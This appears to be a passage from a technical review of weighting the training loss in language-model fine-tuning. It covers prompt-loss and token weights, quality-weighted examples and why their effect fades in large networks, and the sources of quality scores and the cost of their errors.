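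The datasets also differ in more than length. Tülu-v2, whose best weight was the lowest, is the largest and was used for only one training pass. That agrees with Shi and colleagues' other finding, that prompt loss helps more when examples are few. Average prompt length, variety of wording and complexity of syntax each have a correlation of −0.5 with the best weight, so three datasets aren't enough to show which property matters, if any does. The best weight correlates more strongly with the length of the benchmarks' prompts, at −0.7, but that figure comes from only five benchmarks.

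The two findings could both be true, because they concern different quantities. The 2024 studies asked when adding prompt loss helps most, while the 2025 study asked which weight is best. If g is the generation ratio, the prompt's effective share of the loss is

$$\frac{\lambda_p}{\lambda_p+g\,\lambda_r}$$

When prompts are ten times as long as responses, a prompt weight of 0.1 and a response weight of 1 give the prompt half of the total loss weight, but when responses are ten times as long as prompts, even a prompt weight of 1 gives the prompt just 9%. Neither group tested whether models do best with a fixed share of the loss weight on the prompt. If they do, the best prompt weight would rise with response length, even if training on the prompt helped most when responses were short.

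The average generation ratio can also be misleading. Vaughn (2024), in *To Mask or Not to Mask*, points out that when ratios range over several orders of magnitude, a few large values can dominate the ordinary mean, and suggests using the geometric mean instead. Suppose one example has a ratio of 0.1 and another a ratio of 10. Their ordinary mean is 5.05, which makes responses look longer than prompts. But the mean of prompt length divided by response length is also 5.05, which makes prompts look longer. The geometric mean is 1 either way. Vaughn gives OpenOrca as an example of a dataset with such skewed ratios, and Tülu-v2 includes data from it.

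An experiment could settle the question by varying the length of the responses to a fixed set of prompts, while keeping the number of examples and passes over the data the same. Several runs per setting would separate the effect of length from noise.

### Later work on token weights

Chatterjee and colleagues used one fixed weight for all prompt tokens and another for all response tokens, which they list as a limitation. Renduchintala, in *Taken for Granted?*, suggests weighting each token based on how informative it is or how well the model predicts it. Later researchers have developed this idea, but mostly for response tokens. No one seems to have repeated the 2025 grid with several runs per setting.

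*VCORE* (2025) describes a trade-off in training on written-out reasoning. Equal weights are a natural default because they give an unbiased estimate of the gradient on the data's distribution. An unbiased estimate is less attractive when a model wrote the reasoning, because some steps may be invented or irrelevant, and equal weights train on those as strongly as on the useful ones.

*PriFT* (2026) compares several rules that set the weight from the model's own predictions. One of them, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by p, the probability the model currently gives the token. If the software treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient, the push on the token's score changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p). In the earlier example, the push on the wrong answer "Sydney", whose probability is 0.1, falls from 0.9 to 0.09. The push on "Paris", whose probability is 0.8, falls only from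 0.2 to 0.16, so the correct answer now gets the stronger push.

DFT would give a correct answer just as little weight if the model assigned it a low probability, and fine-tuning is often meant to teach such answers. *InfoSFT* (2026) argues that equal weights and weights proportional to probability both handle this trade-off badly. It gives the most weight to tokens that the model predicts with middling confidence, and reports better generalisation and less forgetting on mathematics, code and reasoning. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) combines the token's probability with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary.

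*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) reduces the prompt's role in training by deleting its less useful parts, whereas prompt loss increases that role. It computes the loss only on selected response tokens, but the model still reads the whole response, so the unselected tokens affect training as context for later predictions.

None of these signals measures correctness. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probability or loss alone can't reliably distinguish a hard reasoning step from a noisy token, since the model assigns both a low probability. The survey's general formula therefore also includes a weight for each whole example, which a developer can set using information from outside the model.

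## Quality-weighted loss: what scaling an example's loss does

Weighting each example's loss by its quality score in effect trains the model on a dataset in which good responses are more common. How much this improves the model depends on whether the same prompts have both good and poor responses, and on how long training lasts.

### The dataset a weighted loss fits

Take a single prompt u. Let f(y) be the fraction of its training responses that are y, and w(y) the weight on that response. The weighted loss for the prompt is

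$$L=-\sum_y f(y)\,w(y)\log p_\theta(y\mid u)$$

Let W be the average weight, the sum of f(y)w(y) over all responses, and let q(y) = f(y)w(y)/W. The values of q add up to 1, so q is a probability distribution, and the loss becomes

$$L=W\,\bigl[H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)\bigr]$$

The entropy H(q) doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal q. The model that minimises the weighted loss therefore gives each response a probability proportional to its frequency times its weight. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) states the same result for fine-tuning with rewards as weights. If all the weights are equal, the best-fitting model is wrong exactly as often as its data, as found earlier.

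Suppose that 40% of the responses to a prompt are good and 60% are bad, and that good responses have a weight of 1.0.

| Weight on bad responses | Good share at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0 (filtering) | 100% |

Halving the weight of the bad responses doubles the odds of a good one, from 2:3 to 4:3, but leaves 43% of the probability on bad responses. Users may see a larger effect if the software always picks the most likely response instead of sampling. If the only possible responses are one good text and one bad text, raising the good text's probability from 40% to 57% then changes the answer from always bad to always good.

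The result holds when the loss for every response is divided by the same number. If the software averages the loss within each example, the weight w becomes w/n, where n is the response's length in tokens. With weights of 1.0 and 0.5, the good responses' share would be 96% if good responses had 20 tokens and bad ones had 400, but 6% if the lengths were reversed.

### Prompts that appear only once

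In many instruction datasets, each prompt has only one response. That response has a frequency of 1, so q(y) is 1 for any weight above zero, and only a weight of exactly 0 removes the target. A poor response with a weight of 0.01 therefore has the same target probability as a good response with a weight of 1.0, because the data contains no better answer to its prompt.

The weight still affects how quickly the model reaches that point. Suppose the model gives a poor response a probability of 0.1, a single score controls that probability, and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.1.

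| Steps | Probability with weight 1.0 | Probability with weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Halving the weight roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given probability. AdamW would remove most of this delay, because the score receives gradients from only one example.

Real prompts are less isolated than this. A model uses many of the same parameters to answer questions about Australia's capital and Canada's, so a good response to one can counteract a poor response to the other. Early in training, similar prompts behave somewhat like the 40/60 case. Later, a large model can learn to treat each training prompt separately and fit the poor responses as well.

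### How weights fade in large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how the effect of loss weights changes over long training. Importance weighting means weighting a sample from one distribution so that it stands in for another. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the loss weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes over the data, they had no clear relationship to the labels. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, about the same as the 78% agreement among models that differed only in their random starting point.

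The weights also had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. This setup resembles noisy instruction data, except that the weights depended on an example's class, not on whether its label was correct.

They also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its test predictions took over 100 passes to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

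The shape of the cross-entropy loss helps explain the fading. Let the margin m be the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's. Once the margin is large, the loss is about e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 1/256 therefore has the same effect on the loss as adding 5.5 to the margin. Training can keep lowering the loss by increasing every margin, and a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less as the margins grow.

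In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, partly restored the effect of the loss weights, but dropout did not. They found relying on the penalty awkward in practice because the strength of the weighting then depends on an unrelated setting. A smaller study, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the weights' effect faded and that an L2 penalty partly restored it.

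#### Later explanations

Researchers who followed up the result mostly agree that the effect of weights fades, but they disagree about why. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, studied linear classifiers mathematically. If a boundary can separate the two classes, weights change how fast training approaches the final boundary but not which boundary it reaches. Their upper bound on the distance left to that boundary shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound, so weights may matter for a long time. If no boundary can separate the classes, weights affect the final solution. The 40/60 prompt is similar, because no model can give both the good and the bad response a probability near 1.

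Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, 2021) attribute the weak effect of example weights to the loss function, not the size of the model. They replaced the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that falls as a power of the margin. Under this loss, weighting an example acts like multiplying its margin by a constant, which still matters when margins are large. Image classifiers trained with it past perfect training accuracy responded to the weights, and their test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy.

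The exponential tail can't be the whole explanation, because the effect of weights also fades with squared error, which has no such tail. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They proved that linear models with more parameters than examples, and sufficiently wide neural networks, end up nearly the same with or without weights. This holds even for weights that change during training, if they settle at values above zero. A regularisation penalty makes a difference only if it is strong enough to significantly worsen the fit to the training data.

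Stopping early is the more practical remedy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it was making balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same final state, and the weights change only the order and speed of learning.

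None of these experiments trained a model to write text, so they are indirect evidence about instruction tuning. Instruction tuning usually makes one to three passes over the data, which suggests that training often stops while the weights still matter. But the number of passes is an unreliable guide, because large models can memorise quickly. Huerta-Enochian and Ko's LLaMA models, for instance, reproduced most of their short training responses. A developer could instead compare the unweighted training loss on high-weight and low-weight examples. If both are close to zero, the model has fitted the poor responses despite their low weights.

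### Weighting and resampling

A developer can get the same average gradient without weighting the loss by changing how often each example appears. Wang and colleagues note that a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating an example that many times. Weights of 1.0 and 0.5 therefore correspond to including each good response twice and each poor one once.

The two methods differ in how much the gradient varies from step to step. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compared them for two groups of examples. Let f be a group's share of the data, a its intended share and g its gradient. When training uses one example at a time, the average squared gradient is

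$$\text{resampling: } a_1g_1^2+a_2g_2^2\qquad\qquad\text{weighting: }\frac{a_1^2}{f_1}g_1^2+\frac{a_2^2}{f_2}g_2^2$$

The variance is the average squared gradient minus the square of the average gradient, which is the same for weighting and resampling. In the 40/60 case with weights of 1.0 and 0.5, the intended shares are 57% and 43%. If both groups have gradients of equal size, the average squared gradient is 12% larger with weighting than with resampling.

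An, Ying and Zhu's example is more extreme. A group that should have 60% of the influence makes up only 10% of the data, so its examples have a weight of 6 and the others a weight of 0.44. The average squared gradient is then 3.8 times as large as with resampling. In a one-parameter problem with two valleys, weighted training that started near the deeper valley jumped to the shallower one within a few steps, while resampled training stayed near the deeper one. A batch of 128 examples averages out much of this variation, so the difference is probably minor for mild quality weights. It could matter when good examples are rare and the rest have weights near zero, because then only a few examples in each batch count.

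Resampling doesn't necessarily prevent fading. If the software draws a poor response half as often, a large model can still fit it after enough passes. Permanently removing examples is different because the model never trains on them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from their training set, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss didn't shift them back.

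*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) compares removing examples with weighting them in image classifiers where only the last layer is retrained. This leaves fewer adjustable parameters than examples, so the model can't fit every example and the weights still affect the result. In its analysis, well-chosen weights produced fewer errors than discarding examples from the larger class, but the weights had to be stronger than the ratio of class sizes. With 20% of the examples in the smaller class and one parameter for every five examples, the best weight was 7, whereas the class ratio was 4. With more than two parameters for every five examples, no finite weight equalised the two classes' error rates.

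### The link to reward-weighted regression

Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions that earn a high reward. In the offline version, the model learns from a fixed record of past actions and their rewards, which resembles a set of responses with quality scores. Reward-weighted regression, a method that Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007, treats the problem as supervised learning and weights each recorded action by its exponentiated reward. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, built on this method for simulated robots and characters. In the terms used for language models, their weight and the resulting target are

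$$w(u,y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{R(u,y)-V(u)}{\beta}\right),\qquad p^*(y\mid u)\propto f(y\mid u)\,w(u,y)$$

R is the reward for response y, V is the average reward for responses to prompt u, and β is a positive constant called the temperature. The target is again frequency times weight. Peng and colleagues derived this form by maximising the expected improvement over the recorded behaviour while limiting the KL divergence from it. A smaller β lets the model move further from the data.

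In the 40/60 case, suppose the good responses have a score of 1.0 and the bad ones 0.5. With β = 1, the good share rises only to 52%, but with β = 0.1, it rises to 99%. As β approaches 0, nearly all the weight goes to the best response, much like filtering.

Exponential weights suit scores with no natural zero because adding a constant to every score leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. If the weights equal the scores instead, adding 1 to scores of 1 and 0.5 reduces the ratio of their weights from 2 to 1.33. Exponential weights can become very large, however, so Peng and colleagues capped them to keep a few examples from producing enormous gradients.

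The average reward V for a prompt cancels when comparing responses to that prompt, but subtracting it changes the balance between prompts. Without the subtraction, a hard prompt whose responses all score poorly has little influence on training. Subtracting V gives the best of those responses more weight. If each prompt has only one response, V has to come from a model that predicts the typical score, because using the response's own score as V would always give a difference of zero.

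Weights equal to the scores also have a justification in reinforcement learning. If R is at least zero, the inequality x ≥ 1 + ln x gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{f}\!\left[\frac{p}{f}\,R\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{f}[R\log p]+\text{constant}$$

Minimising the weighted loss therefore raises a lower bound on the model's expected reward. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) state this bound in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* for rewards of 0 or 1, which correspond to filtering, and point out that it loosens as the model moves away from the data. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, also interpret training on filtered data as raising a lower bound on expected reward, and extend this to data with quality scores.

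Raising the bound does not necessarily maximise the reward. With scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the expected reward in the 40/60 case is 0.70 without weights, 0.79 with weights equal to the scores and 1.00 with filtering. Reward-weighted regression gets closer to the maximum by repeatedly sampling new responses from the improved model and weighting them again. The share of good responses would rise from 57% after one round to 73% after two and 84% after three. Quality-weighted fine-tuning on a fixed dataset does only the first round.

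Positive weights never directly push a response's probability down, so a poor response loses probability only when another response gains it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that training without negative examples keeps the model closer to its data, which makes training more stable but limits how much the model can improve before it needs new samples.

### Earlier work on unreliable labels

Weighting doubtful examples is older than instruction tuning. *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for selecting and weighting data during training, traces the idea to methods for classifiers with noisy labels. Ren and colleagues set each example's weight by checking whether its gradient pointed in the same direction as the gradient on a trusted validation set. Shu and colleagues' Meta-Weight-Net learned a function that assigns the weights. Both methods need some reliable data to judge the rest against.

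Later methods for language models don't always weight examples by quality. *DataFlex* describes one that gives larger weights to examples with higher loss, which could emphasise wrong answers in noisy data. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) give more weight to problems that the model usually fails, assuming that the supplied solutions are correct.

Chang, Demberg and Marin (2021), in *Jointly Improving Language Understanding and Generation with Quality-Weighted Weak Supervision*, came closer to quality-weighted instruction tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on a few human-written examples and used it to write descriptions for structured data, such as a restaurant's name, price and location. After filtering out descriptions that didn't match the data well enough, they had about 500,000 pairs. They trained a second, smaller model on these pairs, then continued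 training it on both the machine-written and human-written pairs. In this stage, models trained on the human-written examples scored each pair, and a lower score meant a smaller training step. This follows fidelity-weighted learning, an earlier method in which a teacher model's confidence controls how much a student learns from each label.

With ten human-written examples, the score for overlap with reference descriptions rose from 0.441 after the first stage to 0.489 after the second. This gain can't be attributed to weighting alone, because the second stage also added the human-written examples.

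### When weighting should help

The argument for weighting examples rather than treating them all equally or filtering out the poor ones assumes that the scores track quality, that the model still learns something useful from poor examples, and that training stops while the weights still matter.

If the scores are unrelated to quality, weighting by them leaves the balance between good and bad responses unchanged on average and only adds variation to the gradient. If the scores rise with some other property, such as length, weighting trains the model towards that property instead.

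Even with accurate scores, weighting is better than filtering only if poor examples contain something worth learning. Ociepa and colleagues use weighting because it includes lower-quality samples "without allowing them to dominate the learning process". A clumsy but correct answer on a rare subject may be worth keeping, though a good answer paired with the wrong prompt probably isn't. An example weight also can't separate the sound parts of a response from the faulty ones. For the Alpaca response that divided 34 by 5 and got 6.4, a weight of 0.5 halves the loss on both the correct method and the wrong result.

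The value of poor examples also depends on how many good ones there are. Estimating an average from good measurements and 100 poor ones is a simpler problem that shows this. All the measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, but the poor ones are also 0.5 too high on average. The table gives the expected squared error of the weighted average.

| Weight on poor measurements | With 10 good measurements | With 1,000 good measurements |
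|---|---|---|
| 0 (filtering) | 0.100 | 0.0010 |
| 0.04 | 0.072 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.183 | 0.0015 |
| 1.0 | 0.216 | 0.0030 |

With only ten good measurements, giving the poor ones a small weight works better than filtering them out, but a weight of 0.5 is almost twice as bad as filtering. With 1,000 good measurements, the poor ones add almost nothing. The same trade-off between shared errors and scarce data applies to language models, though they are far more complicated.

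Chang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The researchers compared their full method with a model trained on the same human-written examples and additional unpaired data, but without the machine-written pairs. With ten human-written examples, the full method scored 0.489 and the other model scored 0.275. With 1% of the original labelled data, the scores were almost equal, at 0.754 and 0.748, and with 5% the full method scored slightly lower, at 0.775 against 0.781.

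The third premise is most likely to fail when developers train a large model for many passes over a small dataset with one response per prompt. This conflicts with the second premise, because developers also have the most reason to keep poor examples when the dataset is small. They can stop training earlier, collect several responses to each prompt so that good answers compete directly with poor ones, or train on the poor examples first and finish on good ones alone.

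## Where quality scores come from and what their errors do

Quality-weighted loss requires a quality score for every training example, and scoring hundreds of thousands of responses by hand is rarely practical. Developers instead estimate quality from an example's source, a language model's rating, the example's effect on a small trusted dataset, or how well the model being trained already predicts it. These methods measure different things, and the last one doesn't measure quality.

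### Rules based on source

The simplest rule gives every example from one source the same weight, and applying it to new data takes almost no work. After reading a sample from each source, a developer might set a weight of 1.0 for answers written by experts and 0.5 for text scraped from forums. The Bielik models were trained with tiers of this general kind.

Weighting by source can't distinguish examples within a source. Suppose two sources are the same size, and 90% of the examples in the first and 50% in the second are good. Weights of 1.0 and 0.5 raise the good examples' share of the total weight from 70% to 77%, but the good half of the second source loses as much weight as the bad half.

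Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, found evidence that such differences matter. They trained reward models, which score responses, on pairs of answers with a label showing which was better. People had labelled 45,000 of the pairs, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had labelled another 110,000. Training on all the pairs with equal weights worked no better than training on the human-labelled pairs alone, but learning a separate weight for each pair worked best. The comparison doesn't include a single lower weight for all the machine labels, which might have produced part of the gain.

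### Ratings by a language model

A language model can read each example and rate it. ChatGPT rated the examples for the Alpagasus datasets. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model rate its own future training data. They first fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples. A second model, trained on the same examples in reverse, wrote an instruction for each of 502,000 passages of web text. The first model then rated each pair of instruction and passage from 1 to 5, giving a brief reason before the number. The researchers trained a better model on the highest-rated pairs and the original examples, and used it to rate all the pairs again. They used the ratings to filter the pairs, but a developer could also turn the ratings into loss weights.

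The rating depends heavily on style. A helpful, complete answer that reads like a blog post gets a 3, while a 4 requires an assistant's perspective. A 5 requires expert knowledge and an engaging, well-written answer. No level explicitly requires the answer to be correct. The scale suited the team's goal of finding web text that could pass for an assistant's reply, but a fluent wrong answer could still score highly.

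The paper itself shows how easily that can happen. It presents a trained model's answer about someone who jogs 6 miles in 45 minutes as an improvement in mathematical reasoning. The answer lays out its working neatly but arrives at 13.33 miles per hour, when the correct speed is 8 miles per hour.

To measure the raters' accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% of them to be good. In the table, precision is the fraction of selected pairs that were good, and recall is the fraction of good pairs that the rater selected. The last column, calculated from these two figures, gives the good pairs' share of the total weight if selected pairs had a weight of 1.0 and the rest 0.5.

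| Rater | Precision | Recall | Good share with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.44 | 0.09 | 21% |
| Model after one round | 0.52 | 0.44 | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 32% |
| Perfect rater | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33% |

Filtering with the first model's ratings would raise the proportion of good pairs from 20% to 44%, but discard 91% of the good ones. Using its ratings as weights would hardly change the mixture, because most good pairs would get the same weight as the bad ones, 0.5. The first model's figures are rough, since it selected only about ten of the 250 pairs. All three raters are also several generations old.

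### Weights learned from a trusted set

Driss and colleagues start with a small trusted dataset and look for the weights on a larger, noisy dataset that produce the lowest loss on the trusted one. This way, they don't have to define quality in advance.

Every example's weight begins at 1. The software trains the model for a stretch, measures its loss on the trusted set and calculates how that loss would have changed if each example's weight had been slightly higher. This derivative is called a metagradient because it passes through the training process. The software lowers the weights of examples that increased the trusted loss, raises the weights of those that reduced it, and sets any negative weight to zero. It then trains the next stretch with the new weights. After a complete run, it resets the model, keeps the example weights and starts again.

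A single step of plain gradient descent shows what the metagradient rewards. Let η be the step size, g the gradient on a training example and g′ the average gradient on the trusted set. Then

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{trusted}}}{\partial w_i}\approx-\eta\,g_i\cdot g'$$

An example gains weight if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the trusted gradient. Ren and colleagues' earlier method for noisy labels uses this one-step version. Driss and colleagues instead differentiate through stretches that typically cover 5% to 10% of a training run, and found that very short stretches made the method much less effective.

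Learning a separate weight for every example takes a lot of computation and gives no weights for new data. A second version therefore learns a formula with 4,609 parameters that converts a numerical summary of an example's text into a weight. Formulas learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters.

In one test, Driss and colleagues trained on about 155,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Their trusted set had 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding. On separate comparisons of the same kind, learned weights reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gave both answers in every pair an equal chance of being preferred would have a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little that transferred to these subjects. In another test, they mixed in 10,000 comparisons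 that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity, and the weights on those comparisons fell during training.

The trusted set determines what counts as good. If it contains only code, an excellent poem may get a low weight. The weights can also overfit the trusted set. In a run that used 3,000 expert comparisons as the trusted set, the first few weight updates lowered the loss on separate test data, but later updates raised it. A developer therefore needs reliable examples outside the trusted set to decide when to stop updating the weights.

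Those examples could also serve as ordinary training data. Driss and colleagues got the best results from the science, mathematics and coding comparisons by reserving 250 for learning the weights and training on the rest. Their experiments covered only reward models, so they don't show how well the method works for a model that writes responses.

### Weights from the model's own predictions

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) needs no external judgement, because it multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derived it in *On the Generalization of SFT* by rewriting the ordinary fine-tuning gradient as a reinforcement learning gradient. In that form, the model samples an answer and receives a reward only if the answer exactly matches the training answer. The reward is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the training answer,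 so it is 10 when p is 0.1 and 1.25 when p is 0.8. Multiplying by p makes the reward 1 in both cases.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average of 18.0 on five mathematics benchmarks and DFT gave 31.6. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DFT reinforcing the model's existing predictions, which doesn't help when the model hasn't learned the facts.

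The same idea fails when p is the probability of a whole response. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A 100-token response that the model predicts equally well would have a weight five billion times as large. In the mathematics experiment, such weights left the average at 15.8, almost the same as the untuned model's 15.9. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities removed the effect of length but raised the average only to 17.2. DFT's success with token weights therefore doesn't carry over to example weights.

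Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning, the method of Wen and colleagues, computes a weight for each example. Before training on a problem, the model attempts it a few times, and a program checks the answers. The weight on the supplied solution is 1 minus the success rate, so with two attempts the possible weights are 0, 0.5 and 1.

This score measures difficulty and depends on the reference answers being correct. If a reference answer is wrong, the program marks correct attempts as failures, and the faulty example can keep a weight of 1 throughout training.

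Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with up to four billion parameters on 10,000 multiple-choice problems. The largest model scored 79.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with their method and 76.4% with equal weights. To check whether the success rate mattered, they also trained the smallest model with random weights that had the same average. It scored 15.2% on the science test GPQA-Diamond, compared with 20.7% with their method. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among the test's four options, so the difference may reflect how often the model gave an answer in a valid format.

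### Quality, difficulty and familiarity

The table compares three kinds of weight for one-word answers. The quality weight comes from a perfect outside scorer and is 0.5 for wrong answers. The confidence weight is the model's probability p for the training answer, as in DFT. The difficulty weight is 1 − p, which is the failure rate when the program accepts only the training answer.

| Training answer | p | Quality weight | Confidence weight | Difficulty weight |
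|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correct but new to the model | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong and unexpected | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong but widely believed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Confidence weighting gives less weight to new facts as well as unexpected errors, while difficulty weighting gives more weight to both. Confidence weighting also gives more weight to popular misconceptions that the model learned in pretraining.

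Confidence can still be useful when the model already knows a subject well. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared the ordinary loss with one that has the same gradient as DFT, on tasks that differed in how well the untuned models predicted the training text. The puzzles in the table use words drawn with keyboard characters.

| Task and model | Average token probability before training | Ordinary loss | Confidence-weighted loss |
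|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | About 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | About 0.01 | 35.2 | 0 |

On the puzzles, almost every correct token was improbable, so the weights removed nearly all the training signal. In mathematics, the least probable tenth of the tokens accounted for most of the ordinary loss's poor performance.

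Wu and colleagues found that a DFT-trained model gave its lowest probabilities mostly to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let". These tokens weren't necessarily errors. A solution can begin in many equally good ways, so a particular opening word may be improbable but correct, and still not be worth learning.

Li, Qiu and colleagues also tested general instruction data with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The ordinary loss gave better answers at 3 billion parameters, and the confidence-weighted loss gave better ones at 14 billion. Measuring the average probability the untuned model assigns to the training responses is therefore a sensible check before using confidence weights. But a high average doesn't show that the responses are correct, because the model may make the same mistakes.

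### Turning a score into a weight

Quality scores don't determine the right way to convert them into weights, and the conversion can matter as much as the scores. For example, dividing ratings on a 1-to-5 scale by 5 gives weights from 0.2 to 1. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 gives weights from 0 to 1, which removes the lowest-rated examples entirely.

Tiers are the simplest option. A developer sorts examples into a few groups and chooses a weight for each, so small errors in the score matter only near the boundaries. A bounded power map gives a smoother result. For a score s between 0 and 1,

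$$w=w_{\min}+s^{\gamma}\,(w_{\max}-w_{\min})$$

The floor and ceiling are the smallest and largest weights allowed. With an exponent γ of 1, the weight rises linearly with the score, and larger exponents push the weights of middling scores towards the floor.

In *QASA*, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared exponents on a model that judges sentiment from video, sound and text. They kept the original training clips at a weight of 1 and added one altered version of each, with a new visual style and a different voice. A separate scorer estimated how well each altered clip preserved the original emotion.

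| Map for altered clips | Five-class accuracy | Two-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 61.05 | 89.28 |
| γ = 0.5 | 62.58 | 89.06 |
| γ = 1 | 61.49 | 90.15 |
| γ = 2 | 59.08 | 88.62 |
| γ = 4 | 51.86 | 84.25 |

The altered clips had an average score of 0.66, which an exponent of 4 reduces to 0.19. With that exponent, the model did no better than one trained on the original clips alone, which had a five-class accuracy of 52.08, so the steep map had evidently removed the benefit of the added data. The evidence that moderate weighting beats equal weights is much weaker, because the straight-line map's 61.49 lies between the two five-class results that Liang and colleagues report for equal weights, 61.05 and 62.58.

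An exponential map sets the weight for a score s to exp(s/β), where β is the temperature from reward-weighted regression. This map magnifies scoring errors. If a scorer overrates a response by 0.2, the weight is 1.2 times too large at a temperature of 1 but 7.4 times too large at a temperature of 0.1. Capping the weights limits this effect.

A floor on the weights limits both the harm and the benefit of scoring. With weights between 0.5 and 1.0, a good response that the scorer rates as terrible still has half its proper influence, but even a perfect scorer can at most double the odds of a good response. A floor of 0.1 lets those odds increase up to tenfold, but leaves a misjudged good response with a tenth of its proper influence.

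### What scorer errors cost

If a dataset has 40 good and 60 bad responses of equal length, and a scorer misjudges 20% of each group, the scorer rates 32 good and 12 bad responses as good. With a weight of 1.0 for responses rated good and 0.5 for the rest, the good responses have a total weight of 32 + 8 × 0.5 = 36, and the bad ones have 12 + 48 × 0.5 = 36. Good responses therefore make up 50% of the total weight, compared with 40% without weighting and 57% with a perfect scorer. Filtering out the responses rated bad leaves 44, of which 32 (73%) are good.

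| Scorer's error rate | Good share, weights 1.0 and 0.5 | Good share, weights 1.0 and 0.1 | Good share, filtering | Data kept by filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 40% |
| 10% | 54% | 76% | 86% | 42% |
| 20% | 50% | 66% | 73% | 44% |
| 30% | 47% | 57% | 61% | 46% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

Filtering with a scorer that is wrong 30% of the time gives a higher good share than weights of 1.0 and 0.5 with a perfect scorer. But at a 20% error rate, filtering discards 8 of the 40 good responses, while weighting keeps all of them in training. That could matter if those 8 are the only examples of an unusual task.

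The table assumes random errors. If a scorer consistently misjudges one kind of example, weighting can be worse than using equal weights. Liang and colleagues trained their scorer on deliberately damaged examples. When the only damage was random deletion of features, its weights gave a five-class accuracy of 51.86, far below the 61.05 for equal weights. A scorer trained on mismatched sound and video gave 61.27. Randomly deleting features apparently didn't reproduce the faults in the altered clips well.

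### Length and style

Length is a common source of consistent error. Suppose that half of the good responses and half of the bad ones are long, and a scorer gives every long response a weight of 1.0 and every short one 0.5. Good responses still carry 40% of the total weight, but the share carried by long responses rises from 50% to 67% when the software averages the loss over examples. The model then learns to write longer answers that are no better.

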